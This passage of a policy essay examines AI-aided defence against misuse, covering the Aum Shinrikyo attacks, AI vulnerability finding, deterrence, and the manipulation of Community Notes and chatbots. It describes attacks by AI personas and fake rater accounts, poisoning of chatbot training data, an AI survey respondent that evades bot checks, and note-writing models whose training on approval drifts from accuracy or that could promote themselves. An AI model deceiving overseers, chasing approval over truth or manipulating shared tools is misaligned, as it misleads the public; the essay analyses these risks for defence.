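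A summary can also affect what people think next. Cheng and Houben (2026), in *Who's Sense is This?*, worry that AI will offer a clear interpretation while a group's ideas are still vague, and the group will develop that interpretation instead of finding its own. They report no experiment, but they cite research on people analysing crimes together, where seeing a colleague's insight too early could lead others to concentrate on it without checking it properly. The concern seems reasonable, particularly since the order of comments alone can change how fair a discussion feels. In a 2025 experiment that Enríquez and colleagues cite, participants felt better represented when they read similar views before opposing ones.

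The simplest protection is to collect people's own views before showing them any summary, as the Habermas Machine does. Organisers could also give different groups summaries from different models. If the groups' conclusions follow the summary they received, the summaries are steering the groups.

### Whether deliberation is too slow

Enríquez and colleagues call deliberation "inherently slow", because people need time to understand one another and change their minds. Many attacks are fast. The ShinyHunters affiliates took control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. An unchecked outbreak that doubled every three days would grow roughly 50,000-fold in the 47 days between Taiwan's assembly and the Cabinet's draft law.

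AI can't save much time by speeding up the deliberation itself. In Taiwan, 157 days passed between the expert advisers' meeting and the final vote in the legislature, but the deliberation took only about five hours, so halving it would have made no practical difference. AI would help more by speeding up the preparation of briefing materials and legal drafts, but legislators still need time to scrutinise a law they will have to defend.

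Defenders of deliberation can answer that it should settle powers and thresholds in advance, so that officials only have to apply them when an attack comes. Taiwan's law took months to pass, but a platform now has 24 hours to deal with a suspected scam, and the assembly doesn't have to reconvene each time. An assembly could also agree that if two laboratories confirm an engineered virus, the health department may close large indoor events for 14 days, after which the power lapses unless legislators renew it. It could decide how readily AI companies should refer users to the police, which people can debate more calmly before a school shooting than in the week after one. They would have to weigh the harm to innocent people. In the invented example of a billion chatbot users, the police pursued about seven more innocent people under the looser threshold for each extra planner they found.

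This answer works well for threats that recur, such as fraud, and for those that forecasters can describe, such as a pandemic. Even then, people who accept a closure in theory may refuse it when it cancels their wedding, and an apparent consensus can shrink quickly, as support for algorithm disclosure did in Taiwan. Attackers can also read a published threshold and stay just below it. An assembly could therefore decide in public who may act, for how long and who reviews the decision, while a smaller supervised body keeps the details of detection confidential.

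Unforeseen attacks are harder to plan for, because officials could abuse any power broad enough to cover them. Officials will probably have to act first and justify themselves later. The public can still agree beforehand that any measure officials take will expire within weeks, and that a randomly chosen assembly will examine how they used it.

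## Turning awareness into prevention and deterrence

Rules agreed in advance help only if somebody acts on the warning. Japan had plenty of warnings about Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. People had complained about it for more than five years, and a police laboratory had found traces of the gas near the cult's buildings four months before the attack.

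### Aum Shinrikyo, 1989 to 1995

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) gives the fullest account of how the cult developed its weapons. According to NTI, an American non-profit that works to reduce the threat from weapons of mass destruction, the research drew on long interviews with key members, some of them on death row.

In 1989 the lawyer Tsutsumi Sakamoto was helping parents whose children had joined the cult Aum Shinrikyo. On 4 November, members killed him, his wife and their baby son. An Aum badge lay in the family's flat, but the police treated the three as missing and did not find the bodies until 1995. Software that pooled the parents' complaints would have added little, because Sakamoto and his colleagues had already collected them by hand. The obstacles were institutional. Aum's legal recognition as a religion that August made the police cautious, and each prefecture's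 force mostly investigated its own cases.

In the summer of 1993 the Aum Shinrikyo cult sprayed anthrax from the roof of its Tokyo building. Some pets and birds died, and neighbours complained of a noxious smell and a strange residue, according to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror*. Nobody fell ill, probably because the cult had used a generally harmless vaccine strain, according to the encyclopedia article *Aum Shinrikyo and weapons of mass destruction*. Members refused to let health inspectors in, so the inspectors took samples outside, and scientists identified the anthrax only years later. With modern tools, a laboratory could have sequenced the residue, identified the bacterium within days and given the police a reason to enter.

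On 27 June 1994, members of the Aum cult sprayed the nerve gas sarin at the homes of three judges in Matsumoto who were hearing a case against the cult. The attack killed eight people and injured hundreds. The police identified sarin within a week, but they suspected Yoshiyuki Kono, a local man who had called an ambulance for his wife and who kept chemicals at home. Newspapers treated him as the likely culprit for months. Using an AI model to search court records might well have revealed the judges' case and pointed to Aum, but amateur investigators on social media might just as easily have joined in accusing Kono.

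In July, villagers near the cult's compound at the foot of Mount Fuji complained of foul smells, and in November a police laboratory found sarin residue in soil from the area. The police then had the evidence a detector would have provided, but they lacked a clear crime to charge, since Japan did not outlaw making sarin until April 1995. No police force had the authority to lead a case across several prefectures, and the police lacked equipment for raiding a nerve gas factory.

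On 1 January 1995 the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported the traces. The cult claimed that outsiders had attacked it with gas, and its chemists destroyed most of their sarin but kept some of the ingredients. So the report disrupted the programme but also warned the cult. The police did not raid the compound for another 80 days, and the Kobe earthquake, which killed more than 6,000 people on 17 January, took up much of the government's attention.

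On 28 February, members kidnapped Kiyoshi Kariya, whose sister had fled the cult, from a Tokyo street. The city's large police force finally had a crime in its jurisdiction to investigate, and it planned a raid for 22 March. The cult learned that a raid was coming and hurriedly made more sarin. On 20 March, five members punctured bags of it on subway trains, killing more than a dozen people and sending thousands to hospital.

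Better tools could have given the police strong evidence in 1993, or in the summer of 1994. They would have helped much less during the four months between the soil test and the attack. Muir (1999) points to similar obstacles in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, including law enforcement and cooperation between intelligence agencies. Japan could have easily removed at least one obstacle by making it a crime to produce nerve gas.

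### Finding software flaws and fixing them

In software, AI has made warnings much more plentiful than repairs. Since April 2026 Anthropic has run Project Glasswing, which uses its strongest models to look for security flaws. By 2 November the models had found 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that in two months Anthropic recorded nearly 12,000 new findings and only 15 new fixes.

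That comparison is a bit harsh. Anthropic's dashboard (2026) lists 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that Anthropic's patched count includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report, while VulnCheck counts only those marked "fixed" in the ledger. VulnCheck also sells vulnerability data. And the ledger grew from 2,736 entries to 7,349 between early September and early November, so many maintainers had probably received their reports only a few weeks earlier. But even by Anthropic's count, maintainers had fixed only 12% of the flaws reported to them.

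Much of the delay comes from people having to check what the models find. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidate flaws and confirmed 94%, but a confirmed flaw may still be unimportant or already reported. Anthropic sent 3,225 reports to maintainers without that outside check. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received some of these reports. VulnCheck says they rejected 19 of 34 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine.

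AI can also write the repairs, though not yet reliably. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to patch six serious flaws. The models seldom closed every route to an attack without breaking something else. They often fixed one vulnerable path and left another open, or added code that passed the tests without fixing the cause. The sample is small and consists of hard cases, but it suggests that skilled engineers will remain a bottleneck for a while.

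Users then have to install the fix, and attackers are usually faster. In the third quarter of 2026, attackers took an average of three days to start exploiting a serious flaw after its disclosure, according to data from the security firm Rapid7 reported in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026). The median time to patch a flaw that attackers are known to exploit was 87 days, according to *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026). If organisations that haven't yet patched are equally likely to do so on any given day, only about 5% are protected after a week. A Verizon report summarised by Tenable (2026) gives a median of 43 days, which would still leave only about 11% protected after a week.

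In *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, Ezra and Zhang (2026) describe what one person can do in that gap. At the end of August, a single operator used a few hundred AI agents to exploit two flaws in a print-management program, four days after the flaws were disclosed. The agents ran on a cheap model that anyone can download, and they broke into their first victim's systems in under four hours. The security firm GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims in 48 countries, half of them schools.

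Still, the thousands of unrepaired flaws overstate the danger, because attackers never use most of them. Rapid7 tracked only 43 newly exploited serious flaws in the quarter. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited just two of the 442 catalogued flaws that it credits to Anthropic. A defender who could predict which flaws attackers will use could fix those and leave most of the rest for later. Such predictions can be checked quickly, unlike predictions of a pandemic. American agencies already set priorities this way. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) describes a federal directive that recommends patching the most urgent flaws within as little as three days. Since April 2026, the national vulnerability database has given priority to flaws that attackers are using or that affect important software, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*.

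### Adaptation and the time available for it

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible responses by where they act in a causal chain. In this chain, someone develops an AI capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Restrictions on AI models act on the first two steps. "Adaptation" covers everything society can do about the later steps, taking the spread of the capability as given.

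| Type of adaptation | What it reduces | Nerve gas on a subway | Ransomware in a hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Dangerous use | Control the sale of key ingredients | Arrest the crew or block its payments |
| Defence | Initial harm from that use | Gas detectors and quick evacuation | Patch flaws and limit what one password opens |
| Remedy | Damage after the initial harm | Antidotes, and doctors who recognise the symptoms | Backup records and staff who can work on paper |

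Japan did better at limiting the harm from the subway attack than at preventing it. That morning, a doctor who had dealt with the Matsumoto victims recognised the symptoms from television reports and alerted hospitals in Tokyo, which took a few minutes and did not require a warrant.

Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons why a society may fail to apply a remedy that experts already know. The people who have to act may not share the experts' understanding, institutions may lack the money, skill or powers to apply it, and countries may fail to coordinate. Sensemaking tools mostly help with the first. The second was the main obstacle in Japan, as it is in software, where maintainers usually understand the problem but lack the time to fix it.

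How much time a society has to adapt depends partly on what Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the "adaptation buffer", the interval between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability. Toner thinks that using this time well is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. For many kinds of misuse, the buffer ends when somebody releases an equally capable open-weight model.

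Recent estimates put the buffer at well under a year. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two open-weight models from 2026 performed about as well on hacking tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap in 2025 was six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for a newer model. The gap looks shorter on more general measures. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months for long software tasks, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports 93 days for one leading open model in December.

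A buffer of four to seven months is tight even for software. If users take a median of 87 days to install a fix, defenders have between about five weeks and four months to find the flaw, check it and write the repair. The closed models that prompted Glasswing appeared in April 2026, so if that lag holds, open models would match them between August and early November. By 2 November maintainers had patched 629 of the reported flaws. AISI warns that the lag may not hold for those closed models, because they were so much better at hacking than earlier ones.

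The buffer also protects people less than its length suggests. Some attackers get into closed models early, like the activist who used access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. Others may not need the best model. Once the buffer ends, the capability can be very cheap. AISI paid about $85 for each simulated attack with an older Claude model and estimates a cost of $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far.

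Laws and buildings take longer to change than software. In Taiwan, more than a year passed between the citizens' assembly and the first fine under the scam law. Fitting air filters in most public buildings would take years. AISI's estimates cover only hacking, so biology may not have the same buffer. If preparation takes years and the buffer lasts months, preparation has to start based on a forecast, before anyone has demonstrated the capability.

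### Deterrence by punishment and by denial

Some attackers will give up if they expect to fail or to suffer for it. An attacker who weighs costs and benefits goes ahead when

p × G > c + q × L

- p is the chance that the attack works and G is what the attacker gains if it does.
- c is the cost of trying.
- q is the chance of punishment and L is how much the attacker would lose by it.

Deterrence by punishment raises q or L. It works only if someone can identify the attacker and the attacker cares about the penalty. Deterrence by denial lowers p or raises c, so that the attack no longer looks worth trying. Bernardi and colleagues treat both as forms of avoidance. Denial also works against anonymous attackers, but only if they know or find out that they will probably fail.

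Fraudsters mostly want money, so denial should work well on them. Suppose a scam message costs 10 cents to send and one recipient in 1,000 pays $500. Each message then earns 50 cents on average. If warnings cut the success rate to one in 10,000, each message earns only 5 cents and the scam loses money. But if AI reduces the cost of a message to 1 cent, the scam becomes profitable again, and defenders have to bring the success rate below one in 50,000. Investment fraud fell after Taiwan's advertising rules took effect, which fits this reasoning, though the rules may not have been the only cause.

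The evidence on the effects of disruption is better for cybercrime. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) studied police action against websites that knock other sites offline for a fee. Well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect on the number of attacks, and closing a single website reduced attacks only briefly. An FBI operation in December 2018 that combined arrests with the closure of many websites reduced attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks. So making the service hard to buy reduced attacks more than the threat of prison did, but only temporarily.

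Many ransomware crews live where foreign police can't arrest them, but they care about money and reputation. In February 2024 an international police operation took over the website of LockBit, then the most prolific crew, and published investigators' findings there. In May police named its leader. Britain's National Crime Agency said that LockBit's monthly attacks in the UK had fallen by 73% and that its active affiliates, the criminals who used its software, had dropped from 194 to 69. Exposure seems to have worked partly because affiliates could no longer trust the crew to keep their identities secret. However, the agency was assessing its own operation, and affiliates can move to another crew. Rapid7 still counted 1,112 American victims listed on ransomware sites in the third quarter of 2026.

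Ideological attackers often accept prison or death, so the threat of punishment deters them less. Denial, which makes an attack less likely to succeed, can work, but they may switch to another kind of attack. In a 1993 study of anti-terrorism policies, Enders and Sandler found that airport metal detectors reduced hijackings while other kinds of hostage-taking increased. Aum behaved similarly. Bleek concludes in *CNS Issue Brief* that repeated failures with biological weapons did not dissuade it, and its deadliest attacks used sarin. Even so, if better defences push a group from contagious pathogens to poisons or bombs, a global catastrophe becomes much less likely.

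For Bostrom's undeterrable actors, no realistic penalty outweighs the gain. Denial can still protect people by making the attack fail, as air filters might. Identifying the attacker is also useful if that person plans to strike again. If the police had correctly attributed the 1994 Matsumoto attack, they might have prevented the one in Tokyo. But an attacker who releases a contagious pathogen may not strike a second time.

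### Imitators and information hazards

Deterrence needs some publicity, since attackers have to hear that others have failed or gone to prison. But publicity can also give them ideas. Alan Cullison's *Inside Al-Qaeda's Hard Drive* (2004) published documents from a computer that al-Qaeda had left behind in Kabul. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led the group, wrote that it had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Those warnings were presumably meant to encourage defences.

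A 1995 US Senate staff study, reposted as *The Aum Shinrikyo yoga cult* (2013), warned that Aum could have imitators because recent attacks had "provided roadmaps for others". Statistical evidence on imitation is mixed. Towers and colleagues (2015) estimated that a mass killing or school shooting in the United States makes another more likely for about 13 days. Lankford and Tomek (2018) examined mass killings over a similar period and found no more clustering than chance would produce. Both studies concern guns, which take little instruction to use, so neither shows how much a detailed account of a chemical attack would help someone copy it.

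AI has made even a vague hint about a software flaw dangerous. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found an unpublished flaw after being told only roughly what it was about. Maintainers usually discuss a serious flaw privately until a fix is ready, and a rumour from those discussions may now be enough for an attacker to find it. In October, details of two critical flaws in PHP, the language behind most websites, leaked early. Ezra and Zhang report that attempts to exploit them began 12 hours before the fix came out.

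The safest public warnings describe the signs of an attack and how to respond, but leave out the method. They should also avoid making the attack sound easier than it is. When publicity would tip off a suspect, the police should be ready to act soon afterward, which they were not in January 1995.

An institution can also use secrecy to hide its delays. Anthropic addresses this in its ledger by publishing a hash of each finding, a string of characters that anyone can compute from the full description but nobody can turn back into it. When the company later releases the description, anyone can check that it produces the same hash. Attackers learn almost nothing in the meantime. A police laboratory that found nerve gas residue could publish a hash of its result on the day of the test, and the public could later find out how long the police had known.

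## Keeping the tools from being manipulated or captured

People who can't overcome a public warning can attack the tools that produce it. A fraud ring might vote down the notes on its advertisements, or a propagandist might fill websites with stories for chatbots to find. The tools' developers can also bias them deliberately or train them badly without noticing.

### Fake participants

Many of these tools rely on counting people's responses. Community Notes counts ratings, Polis counts votes, and a government checking whether the public will accept a new police power counts survey answers. Fake participants, which are accounts run by software or a single operator that pose as many independent people, can distort any of these counts.

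Platforms have mostly caught fake accounts by looking for ones that behave too much alike, such as hundreds posting the same sentence within a minute. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn that one operator can now run thousands of AI personas, each with its own slang and posting habits. These "swarms" can join a community, stay for months and test which messages work. The paper, whose authors include Bostrom and Tang, proposes policies but doesn't measure a working swarm. Its main precedent is the Twitter campaign by Russia's Internet Research Agency in 2016, when 1% of users saw 70% of what the agency posted there, with no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. That is fairly reassuring about persuasion, but fake participants who only need to shift a count don't have to persuade anybody.

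Surveys are already vulnerable to manipulation. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), Sean Westwood built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks, the questions researchers use to weed out bots and careless people. Passing those checks is therefore poor evidence that a human answered.

Polis has a similar weakness. In the earlier invented example, the proposal to make platforms repay scam victims scored 0.49 because 70% of each group supported it. Suppose scammers add 20 accounts that vote like the group of 20 on everything else but oppose repayment. Support in that group falls to 35%, the score falls to about 0.25, and the result looks like an ordinary disagreement.

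### Bridging algorithms and false records

Bridging algorithms resist one-sided voting, so 1,000 accounts with similar records can barely raise a note's score. But the algorithms estimate each account's viewpoint from its past ratings. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) showed that accounts can first build false records of disagreeing with one another and then all support the same note, which the algorithm scores as agreement between opposing camps.

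The researchers simulated the attack on real ratings up to January 2025. Fewer than ten extra ratings would have lifted up to 10.7% of notes with below-median quality scores over the threshold for display. No note that already scored low enough to count as Not Helpful could be lifted with so few ratings. The researchers estimated the cost at about $30 a note, almost all of it for maintaining the accounts. These figures cover only the core formula. X also looks for accounts whose ratings move together, so an attacker who reuses accounts becomes easier to spot.

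The paper describes a safeguard X has since added. X asks some contributors to rate particular notes, recalculates each note's score from those ratings alone, and withholds the note if the two scores differ too much. Attackers can't choose whom X asks, so if X asked 1% of contributors, attackers would need 100 times as many accounts, raising the cost from $30 to about $3,000. This seems better than the alternatives Selvam and colleagues considered. Stricter identity checks would exclude some honest volunteers, and a higher threshold would hide or delay good notes. Four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes, so an outside test of the safeguard would be useful.

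The safeguard stops attackers from getting a bad note shown, but not from suppressing a good one by voting it down. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated raters and found that a dishonest minority of 5–20% could suppress the notes it targeted. The code's filter removes raters who keep disagreeing with the final verdicts. It worked while bad raters were rare, but at about 12% they began to determine the verdicts themselves, and the filter stopped catching them. Real raters may behave differently, and attackers would need many accounts to make up 12% of a large programme.

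Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes an actual case with far fewer accounts, in which five worked together during the 2024 British election. They voted against 97% of the corrective notes on 84 posts by the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and other Conservative accounts, and wrote their own notes saying that no correction was needed. An unusually high share of the corrections then disappeared. Nobody knows who ran the accounts, and some of their arguments were right. It is also unclear how many of the corrections would have disappeared anyway, since many honest Conservatives presumably disliked them too.

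The British group left some obvious signs, such as accounts that sometimes posted identical text and two that were active almost only during the election. A more careful group would be difficult to tell apart from honest partisans, who can block a note without any coordination, as they seem to have done with the corrections about Spencer Pratt. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) treats this as a problem with the design itself. Whether or not the blocking is coordinated, the reader sees a post without a note. Researchers can look for manipulation on X because it publishes the ratings, but when Truong and colleagues did their study, Meta and TikTok gave outsiders neither the data nor the algorithm.

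### Proof of personhood and anonymity

The obvious remedy for fake participants is to require proof that each account belongs to a different person. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues propose a way to do this in *Personhood credentials* (2025). An issuer, perhaps a government, checks that someone is real and gives them a single credential. They can then use it on websites without revealing their name, and different websites can't link their accounts. An operator with one credential can't use it to vote through a thousand accounts.

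Schroeder and colleagues support stronger proof of identity but warn that millions of people have no formal ID, biometric checks endanger privacy, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. People could also sell or lend their credentials. If five real people ran the five British accounts, all five accounts would have passed an identity check.

Anonymity also protects people who report dangerous groups. Aum Shinrikyo murdered a lawyer who was helping families complain about it, so a system that exposes people who complain about such a group could get them killed. Even a well-designed credential requires people to trust the issuer not to keep a record, and frightened witnesses may be unwilling to do that.

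A reasonable compromise is to require proof of personhood for votes and ratings, but not for tips or arguments. Inspectors can check a report of a strange smell no matter who sends it, but another vote for a proposal is informative only if it comes from a person who hasn't already voted.

Organisers can also avoid open voting by choosing participants at random, as Taiwan did when it texted 200,000 phone numbers. If the country has 30 million mobile numbers, an operator who controls 100 of them can expect less than one invitation, and one who controls 10,000 can expect about 67. Since only 0.9% of the people invited gave a valid reply, and fake participants would always reply, those 67 would make up nearly 4% of the pool. That is still tolerable, but a low response rate is a security problem as well as a statistical one.

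### Polluted sources

A chatbot can pick up false claims from its training data or from pages it finds when it searches the web. The best-known attempt to exploit this is the Pravda network, more than 190 pro-Russian websites that a French government agency exposed in 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a European language model, says the network published over 3.6 million articles that year, apparently more to get into AI training data than to reach human readers.

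Small groups can copy the method, since AI now writes the articles. The French advertising agency that Anthropic caught had about 70 invented news sites. The people running such sites can be careless. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examined 84 websites in one AI-driven campaign and found leftover instructions to the model on 50 of them, including "Talk About Putin Positively".

Researchers disagree about how often this changes what chatbots tell people. NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that ten chatbots repeated the Pravda network's claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* objects that NewsGuard published neither its full set of questions nor its coding rules, used obscure questions designed to get past safeguards, and counted some answers as repeating a claim even though they flagged it as disinformation. The paper's test found false claims in only 5% of answers. NewsGuard's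 later *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate above 28%, but for false news claims in general.

Three more audits followed in the second half of 2026. InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) summarises one by Demos, a British think tank. The Global Disinformation Index, which rates news sites, published another, *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). In the largest, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), Greene and Shapiro collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models.

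| Audit | What the researchers asked about | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Claims from the Pravda network | 33% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | 13 questions on Kremlin claims, five of them NewsGuard's | 5% |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | Ten false claims in the news | Over 28% |
| Demos, via InternetUA, July 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned Russian outlet | About 17% |
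| GDI, October 2026 | Topics with little or no mainstream coverage | About 70%, many with a caveat |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 6,000 questions drawn from propaganda and ordinary news | Under 10% |

Much of the variation comes from the choice of questions. Chatbots do well on subjects that reliable outlets have covered and badly on "data voids", where reliable sources have published almost nothing. GDI asked only about data voids. It also counted an answer as repeating a claim even if the chatbot then questioned it. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Mistral's model presented it as true in 48% and Claude in 28%, or about 34% and 20% of all their answers.

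For most questions, then, the danger looks modest, and chatbots may even be better than what people used before. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) put 30 questions about recent false stories to six chatbots, which debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. The chatbots failed less often than ordinary search results, but the AI summaries at the top of search pages failed more often than either. These tests were in English, and results may be worse in other languages. Greene and Shapiro and their partners asked chatbots about voting in the 2026 American election, and every major commercial model did much worse in Spanish.

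Voids are more worrying for defence against small groups, because an attacker can create one by inventing an event, such as a bridge collapse, that reliable outlets have had no reason to write about. Reliable coverage is also scarce in the first hours after a real attack, when people most need answers. Warning signs include sources that all trace back to the same place and answers that change when the question is repeated. GDI asked Mistral's model eight times whether Russia had taken a certain Ukrainian village, and the answers ranged from "no evidence" to a flat yes.

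Developers can keep known propaganda sites out of training data and search results. *TildeOpen LLM* removed the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions from its training data. When GDI blocked 191 sites from Claude's searches, the number of answers that drew on them fell from 30 out of 34 to one. But blocking made no clear difference to how many answers agreed with a false claim, perhaps because other pages repeated it. Attackers can also register new sites. Someone has to decide which sites to block, and a government with that power could block its critics.

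Filling the void is slower but less open to abuse. Research that NPR cites suggests fact-checks can greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data. For a new rumour, the correction has to be on a page that chatbots can find and open, which gives election offices and health departments another reason to let bots access their websites.

### X's own note writers

Community Notes was meant to let users, not the company, decide which posts needed correcting. *X handed fact-checking to the crowd. Then it became the crowd* (DiResta, 2026) reports that in September 2026 six accounts run by X wrote more than 90% of all AI notes and 55% of all the notes rated Helpful. The change was quick, since all AI writers together had produced only 7.4% of proposed notes between September 2025 and March 2026, according to the R Street Institute.

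Notes from X's bots succeed about as often as those from other leading bots, but X can afford to write more of them. Its accounts drafted about 240,000 notes in June to get roughly 3,600 Helpful ones, or about 67 drafts for each success. An outside developer has to pay for Grok and for much of the data that X's engineers get free.

Miller and colleagues, who work for X, had published the company's case about two weeks earlier. Users' ratings still decide which notes appear. X's AI writer uses the same public interface and faces the same quotas as other AI writers. Its notes carry an AI label, and anyone can read its code and prompts. These protections make it harder for an owner to push a false correction, which would have to get past raters from both sides, in public.

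But raters can only judge notes that somebody has written. A company that writes most of the successful notes strongly influences which posts get corrected, and it could quietly avoid posts by its owner or advertisers. There's no evidence that X does this, but reading the code might not reveal it if it did. One of the two models that write the notes is a specially trained version of Grok, and any tendency to avoid certain posts would show only in the notes it writes.

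Outsiders could test for such a bias with the swap test that Forethought suggests, which changes only the company or politician named in a post. They could also compare how often X's accounts and independent writers propose notes on posts about X's owner. If X's accounts skipped far more of these posts than independent writers did, X would need to explain why.

The simplest remedy is to cap any one operator's share, but if X limited its accounts to a quarter of Helpful notes and nobody filled the gap, 40% of all Helpful notes would disappear. Giving independent writers free access to Grok and X's data would cost X money but wouldn't reduce the number of corrections readers see, so it seems the better place to start.

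### Slow errors

Developers can also make a tool worse while trying to improve it. Forethought uses the term "epistemic misalignment" for cases where a powerful tool steers people away from the truth without their noticing. This can happen when developers can't measure truth directly and instead train the tool on something easier to measure, such as whether people like its answers.

Suppose 90% of an AI note writer's drafts are accurate, and raters approve half of the accurate drafts but 70% of the false ones because the false ones sound more convincing. If the developer trains each new version to imitate the approved drafts, the ratio of accurate to false drafts falls by two sevenths each time. After seven rounds, only 46% of drafts are accurate, but the approval rate has risen from 52% to 61%, so the model appears to be improving by the developer's main measure. These numbers are invented,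 and accuracy would rise instead if raters preferred accurate notes, as they often do. But X does train one of its note-writing models on what raters found helpful, so someone should check whether that model's drafts are becoming less accurate.

The check can't rely on approval. An independent group could thoroughly research a random sample of 400 notes each year. If 90% were accurate, the estimate would be within about three percentage points of the true figure. At an hour a note, this would take one person ten weeks. Using another AI model as the checker would be cheaper, but Forethought points out that errors in the first model may compound in the next.

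The problem is more serious for some tools than others. Forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened, so Forethought worries less about forecasting tools, at least on questions that resolve soon. It worries most about AI that helps people with conceptual questions, where an answer can feel clarifying without being right.

For tools that track misinformation, Forethought's main concern is "trust lock-in". People adopt tools they trust and trust tools that many others use, so an early, mediocre tool can keep its position after better ones appear. It might also recommend itself over its rivals. Forethought offers arguments for this but no experiments. The experiments by Jones and colleagues fit the concern, since people favoured the accurate assistant only when they learned how its earlier advice had turned out.

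Forethought therefore proposes open systems that outsiders can inspect and test, with a record that people can use to settle disputes about which tools deserve trust. Ideally, organisations that don't depend on profit or political influence would build these systems. Since those organisations rarely have enough computing power, they could instead publish evaluations of other people's tools, which costs much less. Waiting for a perfect tool wouldn't help, because early users would adopt another one in the meantime.

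Openness also helps attackers, because they can study the system. Anyone can use X's published code and ratings to estimate how the algorithm will score an account, which is part of why the attack in *Gaming Consensus* took few resources. X publishes the ratings 48 hours late, which makes live manipulation a little harder. On balance, the openness still seems worth it, because it also let outside researchers help find and fix the weakness.

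Even a trustworthy tool can leave people less able to manage without it, which Forethought calls "epistemic dependency". Community Notes was losing volunteers before AI writers arrived. Truong and colleagues report that the share of note writers still active six months after their first note fell from 63% in early 2023 to 44% in late 2024, and that people whose notes never appear are more likely to quit. AI writers could speed up these departures by getting to the easy posts first, though nobody has tested that. In June 2026, 30% of posts with a Helpful note had no AI proposal, so losing the human writers would leave gaps that AI doesn't yet fill. A health department that relies on AI to find and answer rumours could occasionally practise with the software switched off, as hospitals practise working on paper.

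## Working out which side is ahead

Even tools that are run honestly and well miss some attacks. How much this matters depends on how many people attempt attacks, how often they succeed, and whether one success is enough to cause a catastrophe.

### The many-attempts model

Suppose attackers make N attempts in a year. Each would succeed with probability s if nobody intervened, and defenders stop a share d of them. An attempt then gets through and succeeds with probability s(1 − d). If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

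1 − (1 − s(1 − d))^N

The table uses s = 1%.

| Attempts (N) | Share stopped (d) | Chance of at least one success | Expected number of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 1% | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 99.996% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 99.3% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 63% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 1% | 0.01 |

If each attempt that gets past the defence has a 1% chance of succeeding, a defence that stops 90% of attempts keeps the risk of at least one success at about 1% when there are ten attempts. With a thousand attempts the risk is 63%, and defenders have to stop 99.9% to bring it back to 1%.

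For fraud, the last column matters more. Stopping half of a thousand scams cuts the expected number of victims from ten to five, and it matters little that some scams still succeed. If each attempt is a plot to release a contagious pathogen, stopping half lowers the chance of a catastrophe only from 99.996% to 99.3%. So sensemaking can be the main defence against harm that adds up over many attempts, but only a supporting one where a single success is enough to cause a catastrophe. Nothing in the record of tips, chat scanning or Community Notes suggests that sensemaking could stop 99.9% of attempts.

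*'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory* relies on a level of competence above which a society is mostly safe, but in the model that level rises with the number of attackers. While attempts are rare, though, the risk is nearly proportional to the share of attempts that succeed. With ten attempts, stopping 95% instead of 90% halves the risk, so sensemaking is most valuable against catastrophic attacks while few people are able to try them.

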